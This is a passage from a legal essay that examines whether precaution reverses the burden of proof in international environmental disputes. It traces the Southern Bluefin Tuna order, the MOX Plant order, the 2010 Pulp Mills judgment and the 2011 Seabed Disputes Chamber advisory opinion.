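Treves voted for the order but thought its reasoning incomplete. He thought the stock was unlikely to collapse within the next few months, but saw an urgent need to halt a trend toward collapse, because the cumulative effect of each further decline made it serious harm. Scientists did not know whether the trend had already turned, so he also needed a justification for acting on uncertain evidence. He relied on precaution, writing that the requirement of urgency was satisfied "only in the light of such precautionary approach".

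He did not claim that customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, required this approach. Provisional measures are meant to keep the facts from changing before the final decision, and he thought caution was part of that purpose. He noted that the Italian term for them is *misure cautelari*, or "precautionary measures". This is a persuasive reason for caution in emergency orders, but it does not apply to a final judgment, which has no later decision to protect.

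Judge Laing agreed that the tribunal had adopted a precautionary approach for provisional measures, but found that it had not made "an explicit reversal" of the burden of proof (*Separate Opinion of Judge Laing*). He preferred to leave such questions to the arbitrators, and warned that a reversal could be unfair to fishermen unless scientists became more certain about the probable damage.

Ivan Shearer, whom Australia and New Zealand had nominated to the bench for this case, would have gone further by finding an apparent breach of international law and ordering Japan alone to suspend the programme. He thought the measures rightly rested on precautionary considerations, but his main argument did not depend on them, because nobody disputed that Japan had fished above its last agreed quota without the others' consent. He complained that the tribunal had behaved "less as a court of law and more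 as an agency of diplomacy".

Budislav Vukas voted against all six measures. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vukas* argues that nothing was urgent. Japan had promised to end the 1999 season on 31 August, four days after the order, and its boats might catch about another hundred tonnes by then. The parties would appoint the arbitrators before the end of the year. Vukas also doubted that the states involved believed the next few months were decisive, because none of them planned to reduce its ordinary catch.

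Vukas is more persuasive about the experiment itself, because the next season was months away and the arbitrators could have dealt with it. The accounting was more urgent, because commercial fishing would continue through the rest of 1999 and Japan might have used its full quota before anyone deducted the experimental catch. But the tribunal applied the deduction to catches in 1999 and 2000 together, which suggests that it did not regard even this as pressing. The order is therefore difficult to defend on a strict view of urgency, which supports Treves's claim that precaution made the difference.

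### Reversal or a lower threshold

The order's terms do not fit a reversed burden of proof, although Japan lost while the scientific question was unsettled. A reversed burden would have let Japan resume the experiment by proving it safe. Under the order, proof of safety would have helped only if it persuaded Australia and New Zealand to agree. Even without proof, Japan could resume if it counted the fish against its quota. The tribunal also imposed the same limits on Australia and New Zealand, which had kept to their old quotas.

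A lower threshold explains the result better. Because Japan admitted that the stock was in a grave condition, the applicants had to show only a credible risk that more fishing would make it worse. A defender of reversal can accept a similarly low threshold of likelihood, but in this case the burden of proof never shifted to Japan.

Alternatively, the tribunal may have applied no special rule of proof. Provisional measures are meant to freeze a situation, and the 1989 quotas were a convenient level at which to freeze it because all three states had once accepted them. On this reading, the judges did not need to decide whether the experiment was dangerous. Shearer's reliance on undisputed facts supports this reading. But the tribunal also had to find urgency, and it based that finding partly on the need to avert further deterioration, which presupposes some view of the risk. The agreed quotas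 probably reduced, but did not eliminate, what the judges needed to know about the science.

The tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber later found a precautionary approach implicit in the order, but did not treat the order as reversing the burden of proof. The order is good authority for granting emergency measures on incomplete evidence when the parties agree that the resource is already depleted, but much weaker authority for deciding a final judgment on such evidence.

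### The revocation and the fate of the stock

The order lasted less than a year. Scoop's *Southern Blue Fin Tuna Case* reports that the arbitrators held a hearing on jurisdiction in Washington in May 2000 and decided on 4 August that they had none. They held by four votes to one that the 1993 tuna treaty excluded compulsory procedures under the Law of the Sea Convention, then unanimously revoked the provisional measures. Shearer had thought their jurisdiction clearly established, so a preliminary finding of jurisdiction can be wrong even when a judge thinks it obvious.

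No court ruled on the tuna science. Japan had complied for a year with an order from a case that should not have been in that forum, which is a drawback of acting early. But the arbitrators thought the order had both paused the experiment and changed how the parties approached the dispute, and the three governments returned to negotiation.

The catch data turned out to be unreliable. In 2006 a review of Japanese market records, ordered by the Commission, indicated that longline boats had caught far more tuna than they reported, probably for many years. Japan disputed the extent of the problem but accepted a quota of 3,000 tonnes from 2007, about half its previous one. A parallel review of Australian tuna farms could not determine whether Australia's figures were accurate.

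Placing the burden of proof on the actor because it holds the evidence does not ensure that the evidence is true. Greig told the tribunal in 1999 that only Japan collected and shared catch-rate data from its commercial fishery. Had Japan borne the burden, it would have tried to meet it with those data, and the judges had no independent way to discover what was missing from them.

In the first decade, the stock did not recover as Japan had hoped. Around 2010 the Commission's scientists estimated the parental stock at roughly 5 per cent of its original size. The Commission cut the total catch, and from 2011 it set quotas by a formula that scientists had tested against many possible states of the stock. By the 2023 assessment, the stock's breeding capacity had risen to about 23 per cent of the original level. The total quota for 2024 to 2026 was above 20,000 tonnes, far more than the limit in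 the 1999 order.

These figures support the applicants' distrust of the optimistic forecasts and show that the stock could recover, so the harm was less permanent than the damage from a plutonium leak from an atoll would be. They do not show that the experiment was dangerous, because the unreported catches may have done much more damage than the experiment's 2,000 tonnes a year would have.

### Ireland and the MOX plant

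Ireland asked ITLOS for a more demanding rule of proof in November 2001. The United Kingdom had just authorised a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make nuclear fuel from mixed oxides (MOX) of plutonium and uranium. The operator planned to start work around 20 December. Ireland had begun arbitration, claiming that the United Kingdom had not adequately assessed the plant's environmental effects. It wanted ITLOS to suspend the authorisation and stop the associated shipments of radioactive material until the arbitrators could act.

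Ireland argued that the precautionary principle placed the burden on the United Kingdom to show that the plant's discharges and other consequences would cause no harm. Australia and New Zealand had not requested this reversal of the burden of proof. Ireland also argued that the principle should inform the tribunal's view of urgency, which was close to what Treves had written two years earlier. It further contended that once plutonium had entered the plant, the operator could not return the plant to its previous state.

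The United Kingdom answered that Ireland had to prove its case and had supplied no proof that the plant would cause irreparable damage to Irish rights or serious harm to the sea. It argued that the risk of pollution was tiny and that precaution did not apply on these facts. It accepted that decommissioning the plant after start-up would be difficult and expensive, but denied that starting was irrevocable.

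On 3 December 2001 the tribunal refused the measures Ireland had requested. It recorded British assurances that starting up the plant would cause no additional shipments of radioactive material by sea, and that no MOX fuel would leave the plant before the summer of 2002. It found that the situation was not urgent enough to require a suspension in the short period before the arbitrators took over. It did not discuss who carried the burden of proof.

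The judges then unanimously ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to cooperate, which Ireland had not sought. They held that "prudence and caution", the same words as in the tuna order, required this. The two states had to exchange further information about the plant's possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks and, as appropriate, devise measures to prevent pollution. The plant was free to open, but the order gave Ireland some access to British-held evidence, which is one of the aims of reversing the burden of proof.

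### Why the outcomes differed

The cases differed most in what the parties agreed on. Japan admitted that the tuna stock was severely depleted, so any added damage would fall on a resource already in danger. The United Kingdom admitted nothing comparable about the Irish Sea. Ireland had to show that the new plant would cause significant pollution within months, and the tribunal was not persuaded that the situation was urgent.

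The assurances also differed. Japan had promised to end its 1999 season but, as the tribunal noted, made no commitment about later years. The United Kingdom's assurances covered shipments during the expected waiting period but not discharges from the plant itself, and here Ireland's complaint has some force. If starting the plant was irreversible, a short wait for the arbitrators was no reason to let it begin. The tribunal did not explain why it preferred the British account on this point.

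Suspending the MOX plant would have been a heavier burden on the United Kingdom than the tuna order was on Japan. Japan could continue its commercial fishing, and even its experimental fishing, within a quota it had once accepted. The United Kingdom and Ireland had no agreed level of operation for the tribunal to restore, so the plant would either start or stand idle.

Judge Rüdiger Wolfrum, who had supported the tuna measures, declined in a separate opinion to extend precaution to Ireland's request. If a plausible allegation of risk were enough, he wrote, applicants would obtain provisional measures automatically. His objection is strong against Ireland's version of precaution, which would have required the United Kingdom to prove the absence of harm within weeks. It is weaker against the tuna order, because the parties agreed that the stock was depleted and the tribunal's limit allowed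 most of the fishing to continue.

Ireland never obtained a ruling on the burden of proof in the main case either. The arbitrators suspended the proceedings in 2003 because European Union law might govern the dispute. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that Ireland had breached EU law by taking the matter to outside arbitrators, and Ireland withdrew its claim.

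## The Pulp Mills judgment of 2010

Ireland's case against the United Kingdom ended without a ruling on whether the United Kingdom had to prove its plant safe. Argentina raised a similar question in its case against Uruguay at the International Court of Justice, which answered it in a final judgment in April 2010. The disputed mill had been running for more than two years by then, so the judges could consider measurements as well as forecasts.

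### The river, the treaty and the mill

Argentina and Uruguay manage their shared stretch of river under a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay. It created a joint commission, known by its Spanish initials as CARU. *Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood* points out that each state has one vote on the commission, so it can decide nothing unless both agree.

A state must first inform CARU of any planned works that could affect the river. Unless CARU clears the works, the state must send its plans to the other state, which has 180 days to object. If it objects, the two governments have another 180 days to negotiate, and then either can go to the court. Article 41 also requires each state to prevent pollution by adopting appropriate rules and measures. The court read this as a duty of due diligence, which includes enforcing the rules.

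Uruguay authorised two pulp mills near the town of Fray Bentos, opposite the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú. Argentina sued in May 2006 and asked for an immediate order against the project. The court refused that July, but warned Uruguay that it was building at its own risk. The Spanish company ENCE abandoned the first mill in September 2006. The Finnish company Botnia built the second, called Orion, and opened it in November 2007.

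### What each side said about proof

Argentina mainly argued that the Statute takes a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to establish that the mill would not cause significant environmental damage. As a fallback, it argued that the Statute places the burden equally on both states, so Uruguay would have to persuade the court that the mill was harmless and Argentina that it was harmful.

Argentina's fallback argument, that both states bore the burden of proof equally, does not determine who loses when neither side has persuaded the judges. It makes more sense as a duty on both states to produce evidence.

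Uruguay answered that Argentina carried the burden of proof as the applicant, and that precaution could not reverse it unless a treaty explicitly provided for this. It added that reversal would make no difference in this case, because Argentina's evidence was so weak and the independent evidence so extensive.

The two governments also disagreed about when precaution applies. *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2010) summarises their pleadings. Argentina listed several open questions, such as how pollutants would build up when the river's flow reversed and how they would affect fish. It argued that Uruguay should have withheld permission until it had good grounds to think the river could disperse the pollutants. Uruguay replied that precaution requires some objective scientific basis for predicting significant harm. It complained that Argentina's theory would require more precaution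 for less likely risks.

That complaint is fair against any version of precaution that has no threshold of likelihood. Uruguay also claimed that pulp mills involve no scientific uncertainty because inspectors can measure the discharges. This is less convincing, because inspectors cannot tell from this year's oxygen levels in the water what forty years of discharges will do to the riverbed.

### Paragraphs 162 to 164

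The court dealt with the burden of proof in three short paragraphs. In paragraph 162 it restated the ordinary rule, which it said it had consistently upheld. It cited four of its earlier decisions, none of them environmental, about a maritime boundary, the ownership of some islets, genocide, and United States military activities in Nicaragua. The judges evidently thought the rule was the same whatever the subject of a dispute, but they gave no reason for rejecting Argentina's argument that the subject mattered.

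In paragraph 163, the court expected the applicant to submit the relevant evidence "in the first instance", which leaves room for the respondent to have to answer later. It added that the respondent should still cooperate by providing evidence in its possession that could help the court. This duty addresses the problem that the actor may hold the evidence, but does not change who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Because the court set no penalty for breaching it, the duty gives a respondent much less reason to be open than a reversed burden would.

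Raúl Vinuesa, the judge Argentina chose for the case, thought the paragraph too weak. The Statute already obliged Uruguay to hand over information about its plans, and in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Vinuesa* he complains that the majority turned this duty into "a mere goodwill gesture".

Argentina had argued that Uruguay had far greater, and perhaps sole, access to the facts. The majority disagreed, because Argentina had produced a great deal of data itself and could read Uruguay's monitoring reports. Vinuesa replied that Argentina could not take samples on the Uruguayan side of the river or at the mill. Both points seem right. Argentine scientists monitored ten sites, three near the plant, which gave them a reasonable picture of the water, but they had no comparable picture of what went on inside the mill and could not check Uruguay's figures at the source.

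In paragraph 164, the Court held that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting and applying the Statute, but that "it does not follow" that precaution reverses the burden of proof. The Court also rejected the fallback argument that the burden fell equally on both parties, because nothing in the Statute indicated this. Its concession that a precautionary approach may be relevant was useful to later supporters of precaution, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber relied on it the following year.

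### How far the ruling reaches

On a narrow reading, the court decided only that the Statute does not reverse the burden of proof. The sentence on precaution refers to the Statute's provisions, and the judges were answering an argument that Argentina had based on the Statute. Uruguay's position also allowed for reversal by an explicit treaty clause.

On a broad reading of the judgment, precaution never reverses the burden of proof in court. The main support for this reading is that the judges gave no reason specific to the Statute for rejecting a reversal. They turned to the Statute's wording only in the next sentence, when they rejected the argument that both parties shared the burden equally. Greenwood's opinion also gives the broad reading some support, since he wrote that neither the nature of the case nor the obligations under the Statute altered the ordinary rule.

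The words "it does not follow" support an intermediate reading. They mean that precaution alone does not reverse the burden, which leaves open whether something else could. An explicit clause might, and so might the inherent powers on which Foster relies, which the court did not discuss. The ruling is therefore best read as applying to any treaty that calls for precaution but does not assign the burden of proof. That extends it well beyond one river, but a claimant with some further ground may still argue for reversal.

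### The evidence, pollutant by pollutant

No judge worked out what each finding would have been if Uruguay had borne the burden of proof, so any answer is an inference from the evidence described in the judgment and the dissents.

CARU requires at least 5.6 milligrams of dissolved oxygen per litre of river water. At the hearings, Argentina alleged that the average had been only 3.8 since the mill opened, and the court agreed that this would violate the standard if proved. But the figure came from a Uruguayan water agency's measurements of *oxidabilidad*, which Uruguay explained is the water's demand for oxygen, so a low number is good. Uruguay's environmental regulator had measured an average of 9.4 milligrams of dissolved oxygen per litre, and Argentina's own scientific report called the levels normal for the river, so Uruguay would have won this point whichever side carried the burden of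 proof.

Phosphorus feeds algae, and the river receives about 19,000 tonnes of it a year. The mill contributed about 15 tonnes in 2008, less than 0.1 per cent of that total, and Argentina did not dispute either number. The mill's waste water averaged 0.59 milligrams of phosphorus per litre, far below Uruguay's discharge limit of 5.

The river already exceeded Uruguay's water-quality limit for phosphorus, so in 2005 Uruguay's regulator advised against any discharge that would worsen the problem unless someone compensated for it. Botnia did not agree to help treat the town's sewage until April 2008, five months after the mill opened. Vinuesa wrote that this agreement was still only a project. The majority held that the mill's share of the phosphorus was insignificant and took the planned compensation into account.

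Reversing the burden would probably have changed nothing here, because the parties agreed on the main quantities but disagreed about whether adding a small amount of pollution to an overloaded river breaks the law. Neither CARU nor Argentina had set a phosphorus standard for the river, so the judges had to use Uruguay's. In *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*, Cariboni (2010) wrote that the clearest message of the judgment was the weakness of the anti-pollution rules along the 508-kilometre shared stretch.

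Regulators measure chlorinated pollution from pulp mills as adsorbable organic halogens (AOX). On 9 January 2008, AOX in the mill's discharge reached 13 milligrams per litre, more than twice the limit of 6, but the permit allowed Uruguay to average the readings over a year. The court said it could not find a breach without convincing evidence that the reading was more than "an isolated episode".

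The evidence for this finding had a gap, which the judges openly resolved against Argentina. Vinuesa objected that they cited nothing to show that the yearly average was within the limit. If the burden had been reversed, Uruguay would have had to produce that average. It probably could have, since the court found only one-day excesses in the monitoring reports. In that case, reversing the burden would have improved the record without changing the result.

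CARU's limit for phenolic substances, which occur naturally in wood, is 0.001 milligrams per litre. A 2006 study for the mill's international lender found that levels often exceeded this limit before the mill opened and were highest on the Argentine side. The court concluded that there was too little evidence to attribute any increase to the mill.

Vinuesa relied on readings from the Fray Bentos drinking-water intake, three kilometres south of the mill. He wrote that phenol levels there had been below the limit until November 2007, but then averaged three times the limit and peaked at about twenty times. Uruguay maintained that levels had fallen everywhere, including at the intake. The court did not explain how both accounts could be true. If Uruguay had borne the burden of proof, the court would have had to resolve the conflict before ruling in its favour, so this finding might have changed.

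**Nonylphenols** are chemicals that come from certain detergents. Argentina found the highest concentrations in the water off the mill and in a sample of algae, and it reported rising levels in the sediment nearby. Uruguay submitted affidavits in which Botnia officials swore that the mill had never used such detergents. The court noted this categorical denial and found no clear evidence connecting the chemicals to the mill.

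Argentina too had an affidavit, from a Canadian pulp mill expert supporting its scientists' findings. It also presented a pulp sample, allegedly from the mill, that contained nonylphenols. Vinuesa pointed out that Uruguay never contested the sample and that the majority did not mention it. He called the Botnia testimony "self-serving".

The burden of proof probably mattered more here than for any other pollutant. A company's denial can be enough when the other side has to prove the accusation, but it is weak evidence that the accusation is false. If Uruguay had carried the burden, it would have had good reason to open the mill's purchasing records or invite an independent inspection. Either step might have cleared the mill or confirmed Argentina's suspicion.

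Argentina reported that dioxins and furans, which are toxic compounds, showed a rising trend in the sediment and were at high levels in one fish, a sábalo. It did not claim that the levels exceeded any standard. Uruguay answered that the sábalo migrates widely, that many other factories operate along the river, and that levels in the mill's waste water were not measurably higher than those in the river before the mill opened. The court found no clear evidence linking the increase to the mill. Uruguay's tests of the waste water were direct evidence that the mill was not the source, so Uruguay would probably have met a reversed burden of proof if the judges trusted the tests.

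On 4 February 2009 a large mass of toxic algae appeared in the river. Argentina blamed nutrients from the mill and presented satellite images and chemical analyses. According to Vinuesa, the algae contained wood fibres and bacteria associated with pulp, and Uruguay never denied that the bloom was the worst on record. Uruguay suggested that the algae had drifted from far upstream, or that sewage from the crowds at Gualeguaychú's annual carnival had fed them. The court held that Argentina had not established the mill as the cause, but it did not adopt either of Uruguay's explanations.

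The mill's tiny share of the phosphorus favours Uruguay, but that share is a yearly figure for the whole river. Both states accepted that the water near the mill sometimes stagnates or flows backwards, and a small source could matter more there during a hot week. Wood fibres in the algae would show that the mill's waste had reached them, but not that it had caused the bloom. If Uruguay had borne the burden of proof, it would have found it hard to rule out the mill as a cause, so this finding might also have changed.

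Even then, Argentina would not automatically have won, because Article 41 requires only due diligence. Under a fully reversed burden, Uruguay would also have had to prove its diligence, but it had better evidence for that. It had set discharge limits and monitored the river at sixteen sites. The court also found no evidence that the mill's discharges per tonne of pulp failed to meet the standard of best available techniques in the European Commission's guide for the industry.

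### Greenwood and the standard of proof

The majority never named a standard of proof. At various points the judges looked for evidence that was "convincing", "clear", "sufficient" or "conclusive", words that do not mean the same thing.

Greenwood tried to supply the missing standard of proof. In an earlier case the court had required a high level of certainty for an accusation of genocide, and he inferred that less grave accusations require less. He added that a high standard would make it "all but impossible" for a state to prove an environmental claim. He concluded that Argentina had to show only that its version of the facts was more likely than not, and agreed with the majority that it had failed to do even that.

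If Greenwood was right about both the standard and the evidence, Uruguay was right that reversing the burden would have changed nothing, except where the evidence was evenly balanced. The result could have been different if the court had required clear evidence and put the burden of providing it on Uruguay. The table gives a rough estimate of how Uruguay would have fared under each rule.

| Issue | Uruguay must show that safety is more likely than not | Uruguay must show safety by clear evidence |
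|---|---|---|
| Dissolved oxygen | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Phosphorus | Facts agreed, so no effect | Facts agreed, so no effect |
| Chlorinated compounds | Probably succeeds | Succeeds if the yearly average was within the limit |
| Phenols | Uncertain | Probably fails |
| Nonylphenols | Uncertain | Probably fails |
| Dioxins and furans | Probably succeeds | Uncertain |
| Algal bloom | Probably succeeds | Probably fails |

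The rule in the right-hand column would be harsh where a river was already polluted. Few factories could show clearly that they had added nothing to a bloom when farms and towns were discharging nutrients into the same water. Uruguay might have lost because of pollution from elsewhere, some of it from Argentina. Reversing the burden is easier to defend for nonylphenols, because the mill's operator knew which detergents it bought.

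### The dissent on experts

Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma voted against the finding that Uruguay had met its environmental obligations, but they did not find that it had broken them. In *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*, they argue that the court had no sound way to tell whether Uruguay had met them, and that the majority had applied the traditional burden of proof to questions that judges cannot fully understand without expert help.

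One such question was how to model the river's flow to predict where pollutants would go and how quickly they would be diluted. Botnia's assessment used a two-dimensional model, while Argentina used a three-dimensional one based on about a year of sonar readings at ten depths. The majority saw no need to examine the scientific merits of the two methods.

Both governments had also put scientists on their legal teams, where the other side could not question them as witnesses. The majority disapproved, and Greenwood called the practice unhelpful to the court and unfair to the other party. But the majority appointed no experts of its own, although Article 50 of the court's Statute allowed the court to do so at any time. The dissenters recalled that the court had sent naval experts to study visibility off the Albanian coast in the *Corfu Channel* case of the 1940s. They also pointed to World Trade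 Organization panels, which usually appoint three to six experts in scientific disputes and let the parties comment on their reports.

Other judges were less troubled. *Separate Opinion of Judge Keith* (2010) defends how the majority found the facts. Cançado Trindade thought the court should have gathered more evidence itself, perhaps by visiting the site, but considered it largely conjecture whether this would have changed the result. McDermott, a commentator writing in a Boston College law review, took the case as a sign that the court needed to re-examine how it tests disputed scientific evidence.

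The dissent makes a good case for experts but weakens the case for reversing the burden of proof, because a court that can establish the facts has less need of a rule for deciding when it can't. Vinuesa thought an independent specialist could easily have judged the rival claims about detergents. The algal bloom would have been harder to assess, since it disappeared soon after it began and an expert would have had to work from old samples and images. The burden of proof would still have mattered for some findings, but probably for fewer.

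Al-Khasawneh and Simma also thought the majority had misunderstood the court's role. Under the Statute, the two states go to the court when they cannot agree on a planned project. The dissenters inferred that the court should assess the project's risks in advance, much as a planning authority would, and that precaution might be part of that assessment. The majority held that the Statute did not empower the court to decide whether a project could go ahead, and that a state could build at its own risk once negotiations had failed.

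If the dissenters were right, one of the main objections to reversing the burden in court would be much weaker in disputes over this river, because the judges would be acting much like regulators. They would still have needed to act faster, since Argentina sued before the mill existed and the judgment came almost four years later.

### Precaution in the individual opinions

Cançado Trindade agreed with the majority that the evidence did not show a breach of the environmental obligations, but he objected to its legal reasoning, which neither affirmed nor explained the precautionary principle. Both governments had accepted that the principle exists, though they disagreed about its legal status and whether it applied. He could not understand why the court had "so much precaution with the precautionary principle", which he regarded as a general principle of international law that binds states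 even without a treaty or settled custom.

He did not, however, ask the court to reverse the burden of proof. In his account, precaution means a reasonable assessment of probable risks, which may require full impact studies and further research before a government issues a permit. A judge can therefore hold a strong view of precaution and still leave the burden on the claimant. His vote suggests that recognising the principle would not by itself have won Argentina its case.

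Vinuesa wanted precaution to affect the result. The mill was expected to run for forty years, and he criticised the majority for considering only the mill's effects to date. He would have considered all the suspicious findings together, along with the long-term build-up of pollution. This is a reasonable answer to the majority's method, because several weak signs pointing to the same source can together be strong evidence. The combined evidence is weaker if one mistake, such as a bad sampling method, could explain several of the signs. Some of Argentina's signs were also weaker than others, such as the misread oxygen figures.

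Vinuesa took a more moderate position than Argentina on the burden of proof. He accepted that Uruguay's failure to follow the Statute's procedures did not necessarily justify a reversal. He argued that both states should bear the burden equally, and that a state that had withheld information the treaty required should have to supply the missing evidence in court. Requiring that evidence would be a narrower remedy than reversal, since it would apply only to a state that had already broken a duty to inform. The majority could have adopted this remedy without addressing precaution.

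### The breach that Argentina proved

Argentina won the procedural part of its case, with the court holding by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its obligations. Uruguay had issued the first environmental permits for both mills before it informed CARU or sent Argentina the required assessments. It had also authorised construction before the negotiating period ended on 3 February 2006. Judge Greenwood agreed that Uruguay had failed to inform and notify. But he thought that its early approvals covered only preparatory work, and that negotiations had already failed when it approved the mill itself in January 2006.

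Argentina could prove these breaches with dated permits and letters, and needed no evidence about fish or algae. But its only remedy was the court's declaration of the breaches, which the court considered sufficient satisfaction. The court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill, because Uruguay had been free to build once negotiations failed and Argentina had not proved a breach of the environmental obligations. The finding on the environmental obligations passed by eleven votes to three. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma objected that if Uruguay had followed the procedure, the two states might have chosen a better site, so the procedural breach could have affected the river.

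The court also held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. A state that skips the assessment has not exercised due diligence, and it must also monitor environmental effects after the project starts. One of the best reasons for reversing the burden of proof is that it would make the state behind a project gather evidence. The duty to assess does this too, but leaves the burden in court where it was.

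The judgment's weakness is that it let each state decide what an assessment must contain. Argentina complained that Uruguay had not properly considered other sites for the mill. The court disagreed, partly because a study for the mill's lender reported that Botnia had compared four locations. Vinuesa answered that the comparison was one page long, and that the study appeared more than a year and a half after Uruguay had authorised the mill.

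## Precaution as part of due diligence: the 2011 Seabed opinion and later rulings

In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting a treaty, but did not explain what difference it could make. Less than ten months later, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the branch of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) that deals with deep-sea mining, found that a state sponsoring a mining company fails in its duty of due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a risk. This did not reverse the burden of proof, but it made a breach easier for claimants to prove.

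### Nauru's worry about liability

The Law of the Sea Convention treats the minerals of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority manages them, and a private company can explore for them only if a state sponsors it. In April 2008 Nauru and Tonga, two small Pacific states, each sponsored a company that applied to explore areas set aside for the Authority and developing countries.

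Nauru had fewer than 10,000 people and an annual output of $34 million, according to Freestone (2011), in *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*. It could not afford to mine the seabed itself, and it feared it could not pay if its company caused serious damage. Nauru argued that a state liable for deep-sea mining might lose more than it has, whereas a state that mines its own land generally risks only what it already has (ITLOS, 2011, *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area*).

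In March 2010 Nauru proposed that the Authority ask the Chamber several specific questions about liability. The Authority's Council preferred more abstract questions and asked three: what duties a sponsoring state has, how far the state is liable if the company it sponsors breaks the rules, and what measures the state must take.

The request therefore came from a state that wanted to know how much it might owe, rather than one that feared harm. The Chamber had no disputed facts before it, so it did not have to decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Its advisory opinion of 1 February 2011 is also not binding. These are reasons to be cautious about citing it on questions of proof.

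On the other hand, the judges were unanimous, even though Treves, who presided, had relied on precaution in the tuna case and Wolfrum had declined to do so in *MOX Plant*. Wolfrum's two positions are consistent, since an emergency order would have kept the plant shut based on an allegation, while the 2011 opinion only requires a state to take a plausible risk seriously.

### From "ensure" to precaution

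The convention gives sponsoring states the "responsibility to ensure" that their companies follow the rules on seabed mining. In paragraph 110, the judges held that a sponsoring state must use adequate means and do its utmost to obtain compliance, but is not answerable for every breach. They called this an obligation "of conduct" and not "of result", and equated it with due diligence.

The judges saw "ensure" as a middle course. They thought it unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to give it no responsibility for private companies.

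In paragraph 117 they added that the required diligence can change, because measures that are good enough today may fall short once scientists learn more. The standard must also be "more severe for the riskier activities". Exploring for minerals is generally riskier than prospecting, and full-scale mining is riskier than exploring.

The judges then gave two legal grounds for requiring precaution. The first was the Authority's regulations for two kinds of mineral deposit, which already bound sponsoring states to apply Principle 15. The second, in paragraph 131, made the opinion more relevant outside the industry. The judges held that precaution is also "an integral part" of a sponsoring state's general duty of due diligence, even where the regulations do not apply. That duty covers situations where the scientific evidence is insufficient but "there are plausible indications of potential risks".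 A state that disregarded those risks would breach it.

This threshold looks lower than Principle 15's, because paragraph 131 mentions neither cost-effectiveness nor serious or irreversible damage. The judges had noted both limits three paragraphs earlier, so they may have assumed they still applied. If they did not, a plausible risk of fairly minor damage would be enough to trigger the duty, though the state's response could also be modest.

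The judges did not define "plausible". The word "indications" suggests that a claimant must point to something, such as a survey or an accident elsewhere, and cannot simply describe a possible disaster. The judges condemned disregarding a plausible risk, but they did not say that such a risk requires a ban. A state that investigated and reasonably concluded that the danger was small would seem to have met its duty, even if it later proved wrong.

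The judges also accepted that precaution may require more of developed states than of developing ones, because Principle 15 takes account of states' capabilities. They said the requirement depends on the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to the state in the relevant field. But they refused to give developing states a lighter general duty of due diligence, because companies from rich countries might then set up in poor ones to escape strict supervision. These positions are hard to reconcile, since the judges had just made precaution part of due diligence. Probably every state must respond to plausible indications of risk, but a state with few scientists may respond in simpler ways.

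#### The support for paragraph 131

The Chamber cited two earlier decisions for the link between due diligence and precaution, and neither gives it much support. It found the link implicit in the tuna order, which never mentions precaution. It also quoted the statement in *Pulp Mills* that a precautionary approach "may be relevant", but left out the rest of the sentence, in which the ICJ refused to reverse the burden of proof. Nobody had asked the Chamber about the burden, so it didn't need to quote that part. But a lawyer who relies on the Chamber's use of *Pulp Mills* will have to address the ICJ's refusal.

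The judges also observed that many treaties now include the precautionary approach, often in the wording of Principle 15. They thought this had "initiated a trend" towards making it part of customary international law. Freestone considered this observation perhaps the most significant part of the Chamber's treatment of precaution. But a state that objects to precaution can point out that a trend towards custom is not yet custom. Paragraph 131 is harder to avoid, because it relies on a duty of due diligence that the state already has.

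### Damage, causation and fault

The Chamber was much more conservative about compensation. Under the convention, a sponsoring state has to pay only if it failed in its own duties and damage occurred. The claimant must also show that the failure caused the damage, because the judges held in paragraph 182 that this causal link "cannot be presumed and must be proven". So even a state that ignored an obvious risk owes no compensation under these rules if the same damage would have happened anyway.

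Some participants had argued for strict liability, under which a state pays for damage even if it took every reasonable care. The judges rejected this in paragraph 189, because a sponsoring state is liable only if it fails to exercise due diligence. They also refused to make the state cover damages that its company could not pay. So if a careful state sponsors a company that causes great damage and then goes bankrupt, the victims may get nothing. The judges suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for such cases. Freestone expected some commentators to be disappointed about strict liability, but thought the convention's wording weighed heavily against it.

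The judges did not fully settle who bears the burden of proof on the state's diligence. The convention excuses a sponsoring state that has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance. If this is a defence, the ordinary rule requires the state to prove it, because the state is asserting it. A claimant who proved that the company caused the damage could then leave the state to prove its own diligence. The burden on that issue would fall on the state because of the treaty's wording, not because of precaution. Under paragraph 182, however, the state's failure must be established before liability arises, which suggests that it is part of the claimant's case.

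The defence does not cover a state's direct obligations, which it owes regardless of what its company does. Under the regulations, applying the precautionary approach is one of these obligations. A state that ignored a plausible risk therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to good laws and regular inspections, though a claimant seeking compensation must still prove that the failure caused damage.

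The Chamber left the consequences of a breach that causes no damage to customary law, under which a state can be responsible for breaking an obligation even if nothing was harmed. A worried state therefore does not have to prove causation to claim that the sponsoring state disregarded a risk. It has to do so only if it seeks compensation for resulting damage.

### Proving a disregarded risk

Suppose a state sponsors a company to test a machine that gathers minerals from the deep seabed. A year earlier, a university published a survey of a smaller test, in which a cloud of sediment drifted for several kilometres and settled on sponges. The state approves the new test without considering the survey. Afterwards, sponges near the site start to die, and another state sues. The water has also been warming, and nobody can be sure what is killing the sponges.

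If the claimant has to prove harm, it must show that the sediment killed the sponges. If the judges think this 30 per cent likely and the standard of proof is "more likely than not", the claimant loses. It would also lose under a reversed burden, because the sponsoring state could show a 70 per cent chance that the sediment was harmless.

If the claimant only has to prove a disregarded risk, it can win without knowing what killed the sponges. It must show that the survey existed before the approval, that the survey gave a plausible indication of danger, and that the state did nothing about it. The university's publication record proves the first, the survey itself is good evidence of the second, and the licensing file may prove the third.

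The table compares the three rules when the standard of proof is "more likely than not".

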